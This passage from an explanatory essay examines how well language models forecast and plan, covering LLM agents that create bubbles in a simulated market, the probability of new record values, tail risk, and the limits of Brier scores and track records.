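In *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models*, Benechehab and colleagues (2024) used pretrained language models in programs that learn to control simulated systems. The language models served as in-context dynamics models, which predict a system's next state from its past states and actions. The researchers presented the applications as a proof of concept and named two main difficulties: handling several quantities at once and incorporating the control signal.

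Time-series models have a related weakness. When Yang and colleagues changed a parameter of the process, the typical forecast moved less than half as far as it should have. A planner who used such forecasts would underestimate the effect of a change, even if the forecasts were accurate while nothing changed.

A better record can help as much as a better model. If the operators had sometimes left the pump off at random, the record would show the pump's effect. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that leading models can sometimes choose informative experiments themselves. Before relying on a plan, a user should try the action on a small scale and compare the difference it makes with the difference the model predicted, because accurate forecasts under the old policy don't show that the model can predict the effect of a new action.

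### Markets that react to forecasts

A plan can also fail because other people, or other models, react to the same forecasts. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this in a simulated market that economists had earlier tested on people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine it:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

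Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60, the value the dividends justify. If every agent forecasts 200, the price is about 193. A shared belief in rising prices is therefore nearly self-fulfilling. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they earn more when their forecasts are accurate.

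Saxena and colleagues first tested 15 language models, filling each market with six copies of one model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the justified value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. Three models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

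In runs with bubbles, more of the agents' written justifications used non-linear extrapolation, such as growth that speeds up, and fewer mentioned the justified value. Written justifications can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, but two interventions support a link between extrapolation and bubbles. Encouraging non-linear extrapolation affected whether bubbles formed, and Qwen3-14B stopped producing them when the researchers switched its reasoning off. Reasoning does not always lead to bubbles, since the more capable models that kept the price near 60 also reasoned.

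Extending a trend resembles copying the size or ratio of recent steps, and it can be the right forecast in this market. When one Gemini-3-Flash agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60, then worked out what the others would do and followed the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 per period, out of a possible 1,300. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously in the same position and earned 320.1. But an agent that improves its own forecasts can also make everyone's plans riskier. Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini made it less volatile.

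Tests of single models also failed to predict what happened in mixed markets. The researchers combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, and ran the market 50 times. About half of the runs had bubbles. In 12% of runs, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods, then became volatile and formed a bubble. A forecaster that copied from those 25 values would have had no warning of the bubble.

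These percentages don't carry over to real markets, which have more participants and other limits on how far prices can move. The lesson for planning is to simulate the plan with its own effects included, using a mixture of agents and many runs. A single run without a bubble is weak evidence of stability when the same setup produces a bubble half the time.

### The chance of a new record

A model that only copies values from its context can't produce one higher than the highest in the record, so its risk estimates assign zero probability to a new maximum.

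The true chance may be large. Suppose the values are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Among n past values and h future ones, each is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the largest lies in the future is therefore

h / (n + h).

With 200 past values, the chance that the next 50 include a new record high is 50/250, or 20%. For the next 200 values, it is 50%. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the values are independent and that the process doesn't change. An upward trend, for example, makes new record highs more likely.

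The size of the new record is much harder to estimate. The table starts from the level that a single draw has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding, and shows how likely a draw above that level is to reach twice the level.

| Shape of the distribution | Chance of also passing twice the level |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on zero | About 1 in 39,000 |
| Exponential | 1 in 200 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 1 in 4 |

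In a record of 200 values, only about one lies beyond the first level, which is hardly enough to distinguish these cases. The answer has to come from a learned prior about similar quantities or from an understanding of the process, such as knowing how much rain a valley can collect.

In-context smoothing puts some probability on values above the record, but how much depends on the shape of the kernel. The kernel that Liu and colleagues fitted to LLaMA-2 changed shape as the list grew, so the model's estimate of an extreme value could depend on the length of the list as well as on the data.

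The way software handles the numbers can also exclude extreme values from a forecast. Bao and colleagues' three-digit scale suited their purpose, but in a risk estimate it could not represent a value that exceeds the highest observed one by more than about a fifth of the observed range. Sampling can miss rare outcomes too. If a forecast uses 20 sampled continuations, an outcome with a 1% chance will appear in none of them 82% of the time. Even when it does appear, taking the median of the samples discards it.

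### How well do models estimate rare events?

Popular benchmarks provide little evidence about the tails of models' forecasts. ForecastBench has included only yes-or-no questions, so it can't show whether outcomes exceed a model's 95th-percentile forecast about 5% of the time. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about such quantiles that autumn.

On yes-or-no questions, skill at predicting rare events barely improves a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin tosses, gets an overall score of about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, gets about 0.10. A developer who chooses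 systems by Brier score will prefer the second forecaster, even though it can't tell which rare events will happen.

In Murphy's study, the agent's software limited submitted probabilities to between 2% and 98%. One type of ForecastBench question asks whether conflict in a region will rise tenfold. The historical rate of "yes" rounds to zero, and always answering 0 is nearly the best strategy for the score, but the agent couldn't submit 0. The limits protect it from extreme mistakes, but a planner who took its 2% at face value for a one-in-a-thousand event would overstate the risk twentyfold.

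A forecast can also be well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. Exactly one succeeds, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which cardinal was more likely to be chosen. Another forecaster gives five favourites, including the eventual winner, a 10% chance each. This forecast looks badly calibrated because 20% of them succeeded, but it is more useful.

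A logarithmic score is a stricter test because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible when it then happens. An insurer could also give the model many simulated lists of 200 independent draws and ask for the chance of a new maximum in the next 50. The answers should be near 20%. A model that passes has avoided the copier's mistake, but the insurer should still check how the estimate changes under different assumptions about the tail.

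### Is a good track record enough?

One could reasonably object that if a model's forecasts have been accurate, it hardly matters how it made them. People rely on weather forecasts without studying the equations. Knowing the exact rule doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since rounding errors soon ruin a forecast of the logistic map.

AI forecasters have also built a strong track record. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. But Metaculus's tournaments support the same conclusion. Wilson reports that the best bots trailed professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by a statistically insignificant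 0.26 in summer 2026.

Profits would be even better evidence, since a trader who only repeats the market price has no reason to expect any. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a company founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are hard to weigh because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs.

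The objection holds when the future resembles the period in which the model earned its record, but it can fail badly otherwise. The scores of ForecastBench's own test models fell from 68.1 to 51.5 without the market price. A company that chose one of these models for its higher score would be disappointed when it asked about its own sales, for which no market exists. The equations that GPT-4o-mini proposed for Abhyankar and colleagues fitted the training run but failed from a new starting point. A backtest record is even weaker evidence if the model may have memorized the outcomes.

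Rare events pose a further problem because the record is usually too short. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says it is impossible has a 37% chance of going 100 years without being proved wrong. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent years without a disaster.

For tomorrow's electricity demand, a model's track record matters more than how it produces the forecast, because thousands of similar forecasts are available and a mistake soon becomes obvious. The relevant record for a plan is much smaller, because it includes only the occasions when someone changed the action and measured the effect. For a once-in-a-century flood, there may be no useful record, and a user has to judge the estimate by how the model arrived at it.
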